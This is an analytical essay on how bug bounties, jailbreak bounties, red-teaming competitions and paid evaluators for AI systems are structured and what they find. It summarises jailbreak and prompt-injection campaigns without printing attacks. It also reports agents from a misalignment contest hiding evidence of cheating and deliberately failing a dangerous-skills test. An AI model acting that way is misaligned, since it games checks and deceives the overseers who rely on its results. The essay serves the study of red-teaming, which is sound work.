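A sponsor can make searching more rewarding instead of making reporting harder. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, proposed that a sponsor plant a flaw in its own product and pay whoever finds it. The sponsor pays the prize for a real flaw only if one exists and someone finds it, whereas a planted flaw certainly exists and can be made easy to find. The same prize money therefore attracts more people to search, and they may also find real flaws. One planted flaw is enough, because any money spent on a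 harder one would attract more testers if added to the prize for the easiest.

Their worked example, scaled here to dollars, has two testers and one possible real flaw. The flaw has a 50% chance of existing, each tester who searches has a 50% chance of finding it, and finding it is worth $20,000 to the sponsor. Searching costs each tester between $0 and $10,000, and the sponsor can promise at most $5,000 in prizes. If it offers all $5,000 for the real flaw, each tester has a 12% chance of searching. Moving part of the money to a planted flaw that is easy to find raises that chance to 22%. The chance that someone finds the real flaw, if it exists, then rises from 12% to 21%, and the sponsor's average net gain rises from about $880 to $1,110.

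The planted flaw doesn't make searching cheaper. The sponsor's average payout rises from about $290 to $990 because it now often pays a prize it would otherwise have kept. A sponsor that could promise about $9,400 for the real flaw would get the same result without planting anything. The method therefore suits a sponsor with a small fixed budget, such as a charity, especially if it values real findings highly and thinks they are likely to exist.

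Gersbach and colleagues assume that a tester who decides to search will look for every flaw, but a real tester might find the planted one, collect the prize and stop. They also leave triage out of the calculation, and an easy planted flaw could attract hundreds of identical reports. The sponsor would at least recognise those at once, since it knows what it planted.

Testers also need to trust that the planted flaw exists. Before the search, the sponsor can publish a digital commitment, a sealed record that reveals nothing about the flaw and that the sponsor cannot alter later. After the search, the sponsor opens the record and shows what it planted. A notary could do the same job. A zero-knowledge proof would convince testers at the start that the flaw exists without revealing where it is, but it is difficult to apply to real software.

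Planted flaws could also help with triage if the sponsor first reviews reports from people who have found one. A flaw used for triage should be hard enough that a careless tester with an AI tool misses it, whereas an easy flaw is best for attracting people. One flaw is enough to attract people, but a sponsor that also wants help with triage may need a second, harder one.

Finally, a developer can plant a flaw to learn whether anyone is looking, which OpenAI could not learn from its six safety rewards. If twenty competent testers searched and each had a 20% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it is about 1%. If nobody reported it, OpenAI could therefore conclude that fewer than twenty such testers were searching. Planting a real weakness in a public chatbot would endanger its users, but a developer could train the model to withhold a harmless invented fact and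 pay anyone who extracts it.

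## Should rewards be open to all or kept for invited testers?

A sponsor can decide in advance whose reports it will pay for, or pay some testers more than others, instead of filtering reports as they arrive. GitHub and OpenAI both let anyone report security flaws, but in 2026 GitHub moved its best rewards into a programme for testers with proven records, while OpenAI raised its rewards for everyone. For jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon, OpenAI and Anthropic pay only people they have admitted to their programmes.

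### GitHub's two tiers

GitHub first responded to a growing queue of reports by paying for fewer of them. In May 2026 it began to require working demonstrations and to give company merchandise instead of cash for reports that show no significant security risk, even if they lead it to change its code or documentation. Merchandise may put people off less than a token payment would, because it sets no price on their time, but nobody seems to have tested this on bug hunters. GitHub also refuses to pay for attacks that depend on a user choosing to trust bad content, including prompt injections in material that the user gives to an AI tool. OpenAI's safety bounty pays for some attacks of that kind.

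In July GitHub split the bounty in two. These rewards apply to reports made from 27 July 2026.

| Severity | Public programme | Invited programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Before this change, anyone could earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical finding, so the public reward fell by at least half. GitHub also replaced its reward ranges with fixed sums, saying the ranges had left researchers uncertain and made extra work for its staff. It can still add a bonus for exceptional work.

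GitHub invites testers who have reported one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. It selects people by their findings rather than their credentials, and anyone can try. Newcomers who fall short of its signal requirement get up to four trial submissions (HackerOne's help page lists three).

A newcomer who qualifies by reporting one critical flaw earns at least $20,000 less for it than an invited tester would. One who qualifies with two high-severity flaws gives up $30,000, while one who qualifies with seven low-severity flaws gives up only $5,250. A newcomer who finds a critical flaw early therefore has a reason to leave it unreported and unfixed until she has qualified with smaller ones, although someone else may report it first.

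Google's experience gives some support to GitHub's approach, since higher rewards at Google led existing researchers to find more of the most valuable bugs. But a few very productive newcomers also contributed a lot at Google, and GitHub now pays newcomers like them least for their first finds. Some of them may go to a company that pays newcomers more.

### OpenAI's larger public rewards

OpenAI is now one such company. Its security bounty opened in April 2023 with rewards of $200 to $20,000, according to OpenAI (2023). ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* (2025) reported a new maximum of $100,000. The changes of 2 November 2026 mostly affected rewards below that maximum. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now has a base reward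 of up to $30,000, and the reward for an exceptional one can still reach $100,000.

The headline figure of $172,000 is that $100,000 multiplied by three bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a multiplier of 1.30 for flaws in recent features and 1.15 for a high-quality report, and says the example also assumes the top level of a loyalty scheme. The multiplier for that level must also be 1.15, because the exact total is $171,925. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that this is an illustration, not a sum OpenAI has paid. In another of OpenAI's examples, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. The new figure is $30,000 multiplied by the same three bonuses.

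If the lowest loyalty level carries no bonus, a newcomer would get $44,850 for the same report. OpenAI's most loyal testers would therefore earn 15% more than newcomers for the same work, while GitHub's invited testers earn at least three times as much as the public. OpenAI's scheme gives good testers some reason to stay without making newcomers work for months at reduced rates.

The quality bonus pays testers to check their own reports. In the earlier example, a tester needed a $250 bonus to make checking worthwhile, and a 15% bonus reaches that amount only when the reward is about $1,700 or more. OpenAI's bonus is therefore more likely to improve reports of serious flaws than reports of minor ones, which probably include most of the careless reports.

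OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for and topped up rewards from the previous 30 days. Testers had already sent those reports, so the extra money could not have prompted them, though it may earn OpenAI goodwill. OpenAI had some goodwill to recover, since Punto Informatico described its old rewards as rather low compared with its competitors', citing $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats.

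Raising public rewards is safer when reports are easy to triage. OpenAI's engineers use its models to find and reproduce flaws and test fixes, which may explain why it could invite more reports while GitHub was trying to reduce them. This is an inference, because Clubic notes that OpenAI did not present the change as a response to unreliable AI-written reports. Besides taking reports from volunteers, OpenAI brought in an outside security company, Cathedral Systems, to test its defences alongside its own staff, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*.

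### Invited jailbreak bounties

In August 2024 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, compared seven developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks, which by then paid up to $25,000.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Anyone can apply at any time, and Anthropic sends successful applicants an invitation through HackerOne and a set of harmful biological questions. They then look for one technique that gets detailed answers across the set. Anthropic sets the payment at its sole discretion, based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. It also gives testers free access to a copy of its latest model with the same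 filters that protect the public version.

Testers must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to publish a jailbreak, even one it has fixed. Anthropic may keep, share and publish whatever testers submit.

OpenAI began with short rounds tied to particular models. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first tester to get answers to ten biological and chemical questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same top prize for five questions in one product, the desktop version of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. In July 2026 OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The company asks applicants for their affiliation and experience, and requires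 everyone it accepts to sign a secrecy agreement.

Paying only for the first success limits the cost but weakens the incentive for testers. Suppose OpenAI invites twenty testers and each has an independent 10% chance of succeeding. Each could expect $2,500 if OpenAI paid $25,000 for every success, but about $1,100 if it paid only for the first. A second tester who succeeded in a different way would reveal another weakness, but any reward would be at OpenAI's discretion. Anthropic's rule of paying for each new jailbreak avoids this problem.

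The table compares the AI companies' programmes. It leaves out GitHub because its announcement gave no figures for reports or testers. The count for OpenAI's security bounty comes from Infosecurity Magazine.

| Programme | Top reward | Testers | Reports or attempts | Findings | What the company made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, April 2023 to March 2026 | $100,000 | Open | Not given | 409 rewarded | Number of rewards |
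| OpenAI safety bounty, to June 2026 | $7,500 | Open | Not given | 6 rewarded | Number and average of rewards |
| Anthropic closed bounty, 2024 | $15,000 | 405 invited, 183 active | 113 reports | No universal jailbreak | Detailed results |
| Anthropic public demonstration, February 2025 | $20,000 | Open, 339 counted | Over 300,000 chats | 4 full passes, 1 clearly universal | Detailed results and winners' names |
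| Anthropic invited test of its newest filters, published 2026 | $35,000 | Invited, number not given | About 198,000 attempts | 1 serious weakness, no universal jailbreak | Results without payouts |
| OpenAI GPT-5 biology bounty, 2025 | $25,000 | Invited, number not given | Not given | Not given | Rules |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 biology bounties, 2026 | $25,000, then $50,000 | Invited, number not given | Not given | Not given | Rules |

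### A closed bounty and a public demonstration

Anthropic tested similar versions of its Constitutional Classifiers first with invited testers and then with the public. These filters read a user's messages and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from written rules about what to allow.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) received 800 applications for the closed bounty in *Constitutional Classifiers* and invited 405 people. Applicants answered open-ended questions, and an Anthropic model scored them from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Most of those invited had tried jailbreaking before, but some were new to it. Testers had about two months to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would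 give, and the reward rose with the number of questions answered. Testers could usually resubmit each report once after learning which answers had passed.

Sharma and colleagues counted 85 of the 113 reports and discarded the rest as inapplicable, off topic or replaced by a later version. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, but none answered all of them.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public demonstration in which anyone could spend a week trying to get past eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four entrants passed all eight, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid the two promised prizes and gave the other two entrants $25,000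 between them, which it had not promised.

| | Closed bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Testers counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Hours per tester | 26 | 11 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Paid per hour | $20 | $15 |
| Passed every question | 0 | 4 |
| Hours per full pass | None in 4,720 | 925 |
| Paid per full pass | None for $95,000 | $13,750 |
| Clearly universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

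These figures are rough. The 90% confidence interval for the hours in the closed bounty is 3,242 to 7,417, which puts the pay between $13 and $29 an hour. Almost $3,000 of the $95,000 went to testers for answering a survey about their hours. Anthropic's chart of the demonstration shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count probably omits anyone who failed it. Neither total includes staff time, HackerOne's fees or computing.

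The public demonstration found more per hour and per dollar, but mostly because its target was easier. The prototype in the closed bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, which would have made it unusable as a product. The public appears to have faced a later version that refused far fewer harmless requests. Participants in the demonstration could also have their answers graded as often as they liked.

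Luck could explain why the closed bounty found no universal jailbreak, but not why it had no full passes. At the demonstration's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the closed bounty would have found 1.3 on average, with a 28% chance of finding none. At the demonstration's rate of full passes, it would have had about five, with a less than 1% chance of having none.

The bounties also differed in what they paid for. The closed bounty paid for partial successes, many of which turned out to be worth little. Testers learned to produce answers that matched the grading checklist without giving the steps an attacker would need. However, one report revealed that Anthropic had installed the filters in a way that let some text through after a filter had flagged it. Anthropic had not asked testers to look for this fault, and a prize for complete success alone might not have brought in the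 report.

The demonstration's prizes may have produced little additional work, since people were already taking part without pay when Anthropic announced the prizes. All four full passes came after the announcement, but also after days of practice. Anthropic doesn't report the hours worked before and after the announcement separately.

### Later invited campaigns

Invited testers found universal jailbreaks once Anthropic gave them a more practical system to attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on four versions of the filters. Testers tried to get past them to obtain answers to eight questions, for top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

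| Filters | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Passed all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Second version | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Third version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Newest version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers estimated that the four full passes against the earlier design took an average of 27 hours each, and that the one against the second version took 100 hours. They found only one high-risk jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of attempts against the newest version. The success rate probably fell because the filters improved, although Anthropic also changed the rewards and half the questions from the third version on.

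The zero for the third version is misleading. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. If a bounty offers $35,000 for a universal jailbreak and no participant finds one, better-equipped people still might.

Anthropic changed its rules as it learned. It raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks, cut them for techniques that worked on only a few questions, and added 5% for each especially detailed answer. It also began giving testers sample questions with their grading checklists, which improved the reports and made them quicker to assess.

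### What invitation saves

Anthropic said it kept its May 2025 round invite-only so that it could give timely feedback (Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025)). The closed bounty produced a manageable number of reports, about two a day. The demonstration was open to everyone, but its grading was also manageable because software did it. When Anthropic checked, only 0.26% of the grader's verdicts would have changed with better processing. Much of the saving on triage therefore comes from setting fixed questions with known answers, which an open programme can also do. Limiting entry to invited testers would save more triage work in a programme that asked them to look for any dangerous behaviour, because an expert would have to read each claim.

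Invited testers can also act in bad faith. Some people seem to have joined Anthropic's programme for free use of its model. Cunningham and colleagues excluded the queries of anyone whose requests the filters blocked 5% of the time or less, and Anthropic replaced spendable credits with restricted access partly to prevent misuse.

A better reason to limit rewards to invited testers is that the material can be dangerous. The demonstration ran for a week on a version set up for the purpose, but Anthropic's standing programme tests the filters that protect its live products, so a leaked jailbreak could work on them immediately. Sharing it with only a few vetted people until Anthropic has fixed it protects the public. The questions are less of a problem, since Sharma and colleagues chose ones that were not hazardous in themselves.

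### What invitation costs

A company that selects its testers may turn away the person who would have succeeded. In the demonstration, one entrant in 339 found a clearly universal jailbreak. Anthropic had rejected about half the applicants to its closed bounty. If the model that scored them picked such rare people no better than chance, Anthropic had about an even chance of rejecting any one of them. Sharma and colleagues publish the invited testers' scores but not whether high scorers did better. OpenAI's request for an affiliation could also count against independent testers. Promoting people from an open programme, as GitHub does, is fairer to independent testers, but it takes longer, and few newcomers will find several flaws in a system as well defended as Anthropic's.

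Secrecy agreements prevent publications that academics want and other testers learn from. They may also harm people who use other companies' products. If a jailbreak of Anthropic's model also works on a competitor's, the tester is not allowed to tell the competitor without Anthropic's consent. A rule that let testers publish some months after Anthropic fixes the problem, or warn other developers immediately, would protect Anthropic's users almost as well as secrecy does.

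Short testing windows make systems look safer than they are. If Anthropic had closed the demonstration after five days, it would have reported no full passes. The average tester in the closed bounty spent 26 hours. In the later campaigns, a full pass took 27 hours on average against the earlier design, and the only full pass against the second version took 100 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 round allowed three weeks for applications, and testing began the day after applications closed. Both companies now run their programmes continuously, which removes most of this problem.

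The choice of questions can decide the result. In the closed bounty, more than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question and only four contained an answer to the hardest. The number of questions also matters. If a technique has an independent 80% chance of getting an answer to each question, it will get answers to all ten questions in a set of ten 11% of the time, and to all five in a set of five 33% of the time. OpenAI's 2026 prize for five questions was therefore probably easier to win than its 2025 prize for ten, unless the new questions were harder. A fixed set also gives testers no reason to look for dangers that the company has not thought of. Anthropic's standing programme covers only biology.

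### The missing results

OpenAI's pages on its biology bounties do not give how many people applied, took part or succeeded, or how much OpenAI paid, so an outsider cannot tell why it doubled the reward. Perhaps nobody had won it, or too few good testers had applied, or a universal jailbreak of a newer model would be more dangerous.

Anthropic has published much more, but its account of the later campaigns omits the number of testers and the total paid, so their cost per finding can't be calculated as it can for the closed bounty. Neither company reports how many staff hours its programme takes, a figure that would show whether inviting testers reduces triage work.

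The number of hours spent searching is especially important when testers find nothing. Suppose testers find a universal jailbreak once per 1,000 hours of searching on average. They will find none 90% of the time in a 100-hour round, but only 5% of the time in a 3,000-hour round. Without the hours, readers can infer very little about the model's safety from the fact that nobody won the prize.

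## What do public competitions for finding model failures deliver?

A public competition limits how much its sponsor can spend, because the sponsor sets the maximum prize pool in advance. The sponsor can usually keep the money if no entry is good enough. Under a standing bounty, by contrast, the sponsor owes a reward for every eligible report, however many arrive.

The entrants bear the risk instead. Suppose 100 people with equal chances compete for a $10,000 prize, so each can expect $100 on average. If each spends ten hours on an entry and values their time at $20 an hour, the sponsor gets $20,000 worth of effort for half that price. People who cared only about money and judged their chances correctly would not enter on those terms, so entrants must enjoy the work, want to learn or be noticed, or overestimate their chances. Anthropic's public demonstration attracted some people with motives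 other than money, since they attempted it before there was any prize.

Much of the entrants' effort may be worth nothing to the sponsor, for example if fifty of them find the same failure. How much the sponsor gains depends on what it asks for and whether it can use the losing entries.

### Prizes for strange behaviour

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which opened in 2022, offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Larger models usually do better, so exceptions might reveal flaws in how developers train them. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest, which had ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. Each entry needed at least 300 test questions and an argument for why the task mattered. The organisers also ran the questions on private models from Anthropic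 and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by tuning questions to the quirks of a public model.

The contest received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned. It awarded no second or grand prizes, mainly because the tasks did not show convincingly enough that the failures would matter in the real world. It paid out $55,000, or 22% of what it had offered. First-round entrants could use reviewers' comments to improve their entries and resubmit them in the second round. Four of 50 submissions won in the first round and seven of 49 in the second. The feedback may have helped, although later entrants could also have learned from the earlier winners.

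Some of the findings did not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reported that performance on six of the eleven winning tasks recovered in still larger models (McKenzie and colleagues put the number at seven). On one task, which tested whether a model would obey an instruction hidden in text it was supposed to treat as data, performance instead improved with size at first, then got worse. That was an early sign of the prompt injection problem that later competitions have concentrated on.

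Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran its Misalignment Bounty from 5 August to 9 September 2025. It asked for examples of AI agents pursuing goals their users had not intended. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports 295 submissions and nine awards: one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250. About 3% of entries won. Palisade paid $3,750 in total, or about $417 per winner and less than $13 per entry. If each entry took only one hour, at $20 an hour, the entrants' work was worth $5,900.

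Each entry consisted of a prompt, a description and a self-contained computing environment. Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in each environment, used another AI model to look for misbehaviour in the logs, and then had people review every example. In the entry that won $1,000, an agent told to solve a puzzle by hand wrote a program to solve it. When the game detected this, the agent tried to delete the file that recorded the cheating. In another winning entry, an agent deliberately gave two wrong answers so that a test of dangerous skills would rate it as safe.

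Palisade wanted examples that would raise public awareness, and one of its eight judging criteria was "viral potential". Entrants could rewrite a prompt until the agent misbehaved. Turtayev and colleagues distinguish this from finding unprovoked misbehaviour. They did not vary the prompts to see what caused each result, so the nine winners show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. Palisade published the submissions for others to investigate, which makes the 286 losing entries somewhat useful too.

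### Attacks in bulk

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs competitions on a much larger scale. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, whose sponsors included the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Entrants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by leaking a patient's records, in 44 simulated settings. The agents ran on 22 models, some of them unreleased, and Gray Swan hid the models' names. It awarded prizes from a pool of $171,800 for the number of successes, for speed and for being first to break a model.

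Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded, at $2.77 per success. Attacks planted in material an AI agent read succeeded nearly five times as often as attacks made by talking to the agent directly.

Gray Swan then ran a three-week competition on planted instructions alone, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and submitted 67,634 for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. The $40,000 prize pool works out to $4.63 per success and about $86 per participant. The pool in the earlier competition also came to about $86 per participant. This is what one would expect if people join until the prize money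 per person is too low to attract more, though two cases can't establish a rule.

From the first competition, the organisers kept 4,700 attacks, at most five for each pairing of model and setting, and tested 19 models with them. Most models, including two that had not been in the competition, broke nearly every rule within 100 tries. After the second, each developer involved received the attacks on its own models and on freely downloadable ones, and the British and American government institutes received all the attacks. Gray Swan published only 95, all of which worked on a freely downloadable model but on none of the proprietary ones. When the researchers replayed attacks from the second competition, 16% worked on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on its predecessor. Google could have made that improvement without the competition.

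A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on these totals. Dziemian and colleagues found five templates that worked across several settings with small changes, and four of the five each came from a single person. The most successful template worked in 21 of the 41 settings and on nine models. Paying for each success therefore means paying repeatedly for the same discovery. Paying more for breaking the model that is hardest to break would probably be better. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none of the sampled attacks that beat the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus.

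Gray Swan has repeated the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists five further rounds between early 2026 and August. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a new three-week challenge, with large prizes for attacks on agents set up the way companies deploy them.

### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Gray Swan could judge tens of thousands of attacks because it defined success in advance. In the first competition, software gave the initial verdict and government experts heard appeals. In the second, a program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI model judged whether the final answer concealed that action.

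The Generative Red Team event at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, was much more open. In August 2024, 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They wrote 200 reports and received $7,400 of a $10,000 pool (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*). The organisers counted any unexpected behaviour outside the model's intended design and scope as a flaw, so they first had to write down what OLMo was for. They also made claims about OLMo that it could not live up to, so that entrants had something to disprove.

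A panel judged whether each report was important, supported by evidence and inconsistent with the documentation. McGregor and colleagues compare the work to a small peer review. The panel sent most reports back after a quick first check, usually because they showed a single example of a known weakness instead of a systematic failure. If each report took two hours to review, judging them all took 400 hours and would have cost more than the prizes if reviewers were paid over $18.50 an hour.

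Several judgements had no clear answer. A request might be harmful or innocent depending on why the user made it, and content that is illegal in one country may be celebrated in another. Judging some reports required a lawyer or someone who could tell whether a chemical was dangerous. McGregor and colleagues thought the panel coped partly because most entrants were hackers with similar experience, and warned that a wider public would send reports needing more kinds of expertise. They suggested that a developer unable to judge reports about a use should consider prohibiting it.

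On the first day, the panel also introduced awards of $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. People then began to mass-produce single jailbreaks, so by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for those. One security engineer, frustrated by the refusals and then by the change, eventually produced the stronger evidence and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 awards. Small payments kept him working, unlike in the experiments where they lowered effort.

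McGregor and colleagues do not say how many reports earned money, but the amounts allow a rough estimate. The engineer received two $500 awards, a $1,000 bonus and, apparently, seven $50 awards. If the panel also paid the remaining $5,050 in awards of $50 and $500, it rewarded between 20 and 110 reports in total.

The event did lead to changes. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false, and the institute changed the documentation to rule out that use, which helps only people who read it. While processing reports, the panel also discovered that its safety filter was more permissive than intended, because the filter asked the model to refuse a harmful request instead of blocking the answer.

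Longpre and colleagues compared systems for reporting AI flaws and found that even people who read the rules closely often could not tell what was in scope.

### Bias bounties

A bias bounty pays outsiders to find ways an AI system treats groups of people unfairly. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, searched in November 2024 and found only five programmes, all American. They searched only in English, so they may have missed some.

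| Organiser | Started | What entrants did | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | Looked for harms in its image-cropping tool | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, a non-profit | 2022 | Built a model to label faces by skin tone, gender and age | $16,000 |
| US Department of Defense | 2024 | Looked for discriminatory answers from a chatbot | $24,000 |
| Humane Intelligence, a non-profit | 2024 | Entered three contests, on chatbot failures, extremist images and tree planting | About $10,000 each |
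| Bugcrowd | 2024 | Tested clients' models privately | Set by the client |

Several of these contests paid people to build datasets or models, so they produced few reports about products in use. Twitter was the only company to run a bias bounty on its own product, and it ran just one. Five entrants won and about 25 got nothing. Before the contest, Twitter had partly withdrawn the tool and published an analysis of its flaws. The users whose complaints had prompted that analysis received no reward. The contest gave more points for harms that affected more people, which discouraged entrants from looking for harm to small groups.

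Companies have little financial reason to pay for such findings, because the people a biased system harms are often not its paying customers and regulators have seldom forced companies to act. Kucenko and colleagues add that a company may see a bounty as an admission of bias. Opening a contest to everyone evidently does not attract all the people who might notice a problem. Even where contests required no coding, the winners mostly had technical backgrounds. The winner of the Defense Department's contest was a security professional, who found, among other things, that the chatbot discriminated against pregnant women.

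### What a crowd adds and what it misses

The table compares what the sponsors got for their prize money. It leaves out judging, staff and computing costs.

| Competition | Prize money | Entries | Accepted | Share accepted | Prize money per accepted finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $55,000 | 99 | 11 | 11% | $5,000 |
| Twitter bias bounty | $7,000 | About 30 | 5 | 17% | $1,400 |
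| DEF CON 2024 | $7,400 | 200 | 20 to 110 (estimate) | 10% to 55% | $67 to $370 |
| Misalignment Bounty | $3,750 | 295 | 9 | 3% | $417 |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | $171,800 | 1.8 million attempts | 62,000 | 3% | $2.77 |
| Gray Swan, planted instructions | $40,000 | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 | 3% | $4.63 |

The prices differ so much because an accepted entry to the Inverse Scaling Prize was a tested set of at least 300 questions, while a Gray Swan success was one attack on one model in one setting. Gray Swan's successes were cheap, but a developer needs large numbers of them to train and test its defences. Most would probably not have been found without the competition, because outsiders could not otherwise have attacked unreleased models. The competition also tested several companies' models in the same way, which no single company's bounty can do.

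Having many participants does not guarantee a wide range of findings. At DEF CON the organisers gave little direction, yet most reports were attempts to get past the safety filter, a familiar task for hackers. Narrow instructions also limit the range. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and argue that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. They then had an AI attacker make 22,500 attacks under different instructions. It succeeded more often when the description of the harm was broad or very specific than when it was in between. It also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined the harm. People may respond differently, but a sponsor could test this cheaply by varying the instructions given to entrants.

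A low success rate in a competition cannot prove that a model is safe. In Gray Swan's second competition, no attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of the 37 settings that counted. If the 12,000 attempts against it had been spread evenly, each setting would have had about 324, and no success in 324 tries is compatible with a true success rate of 0.9%. The calculation also assumes that future attackers are no better than these entrants. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as a measure of security in real use. Entrants could see the whole conversation before attacking, which real attackers usually can't, but they had only one turn to succeed.

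## How should independent evaluators be paid?

Evaluation organisations can provide a record of careful tests that found no problem, which bounties and competitions mostly lack. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model could give real help with a biological weapon, and a thorough evaluation would detect this 80% of the time. If the evaluation finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8%. If a hasty evaluation that would detect the danger only 20% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 26%. The two reports might look alike, but only the thorough one gives the developer much reason to go ahead.

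Paying per finding would not support the thorough evaluation. It has a 24% chance of finding the danger, so if it costs $100,000, the evaluator would need a reward of about $417,000 to break even on average. If the model had only a 3% chance of being dangerous, the reward would have to be about $4.2 million. Evaluators would therefore avoid the models most likely to be safe, and would have a reason to call borderline behaviour a failure. A fixed fee removes both problems, but it pays a hasty evaluator as much as a thorough one, and the payer may prefer a particular answer.

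### When the company under test pays

In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no auditing market that worked differently.

An evaluator can soften a report without lying, for example by choosing a milder test or scoring unclear answers in the model's favor. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator earns a profit of $300,000 a year from one developer, and a critical report makes it 40 percentage points more likely to lose that work. Softening the report is then worth $120,000 a year. If somebody independently repeats one evaluation in five and always notices a softened one, honesty is more profitable only if exposure would cost the evaluator more than $600,000. A firm with many clients may have that much to lose, but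 a small one with two clients may not. If nobody repeats evaluations, the evaluator always has a financial incentive to soften its reports.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring certain heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions in three seasons each year and report to the regulator. By the time of the study, plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but testing a typical textile plant properly cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

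The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system and left the others under the old one. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants, so the plant could no longer pick one. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the report showed. Engineering colleges that did not compete for the same work made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, half of them within ten days. These repeat readings are called back-checks.

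In the second year, the researchers also tied the fee to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. These amounts kept the average fee the same.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at a sample of plants under the old system, which show how accurate ordinary audits were. The table's first two rows cover airborne particles, and "just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of it. The last two rows cover all pollutants.

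| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Audit readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Audit readings within the limit, compared with back-checks | 29 points higher | 5 points higher |
| Average understatement of pollution (standard deviations) | 0.30 | 0.09 |

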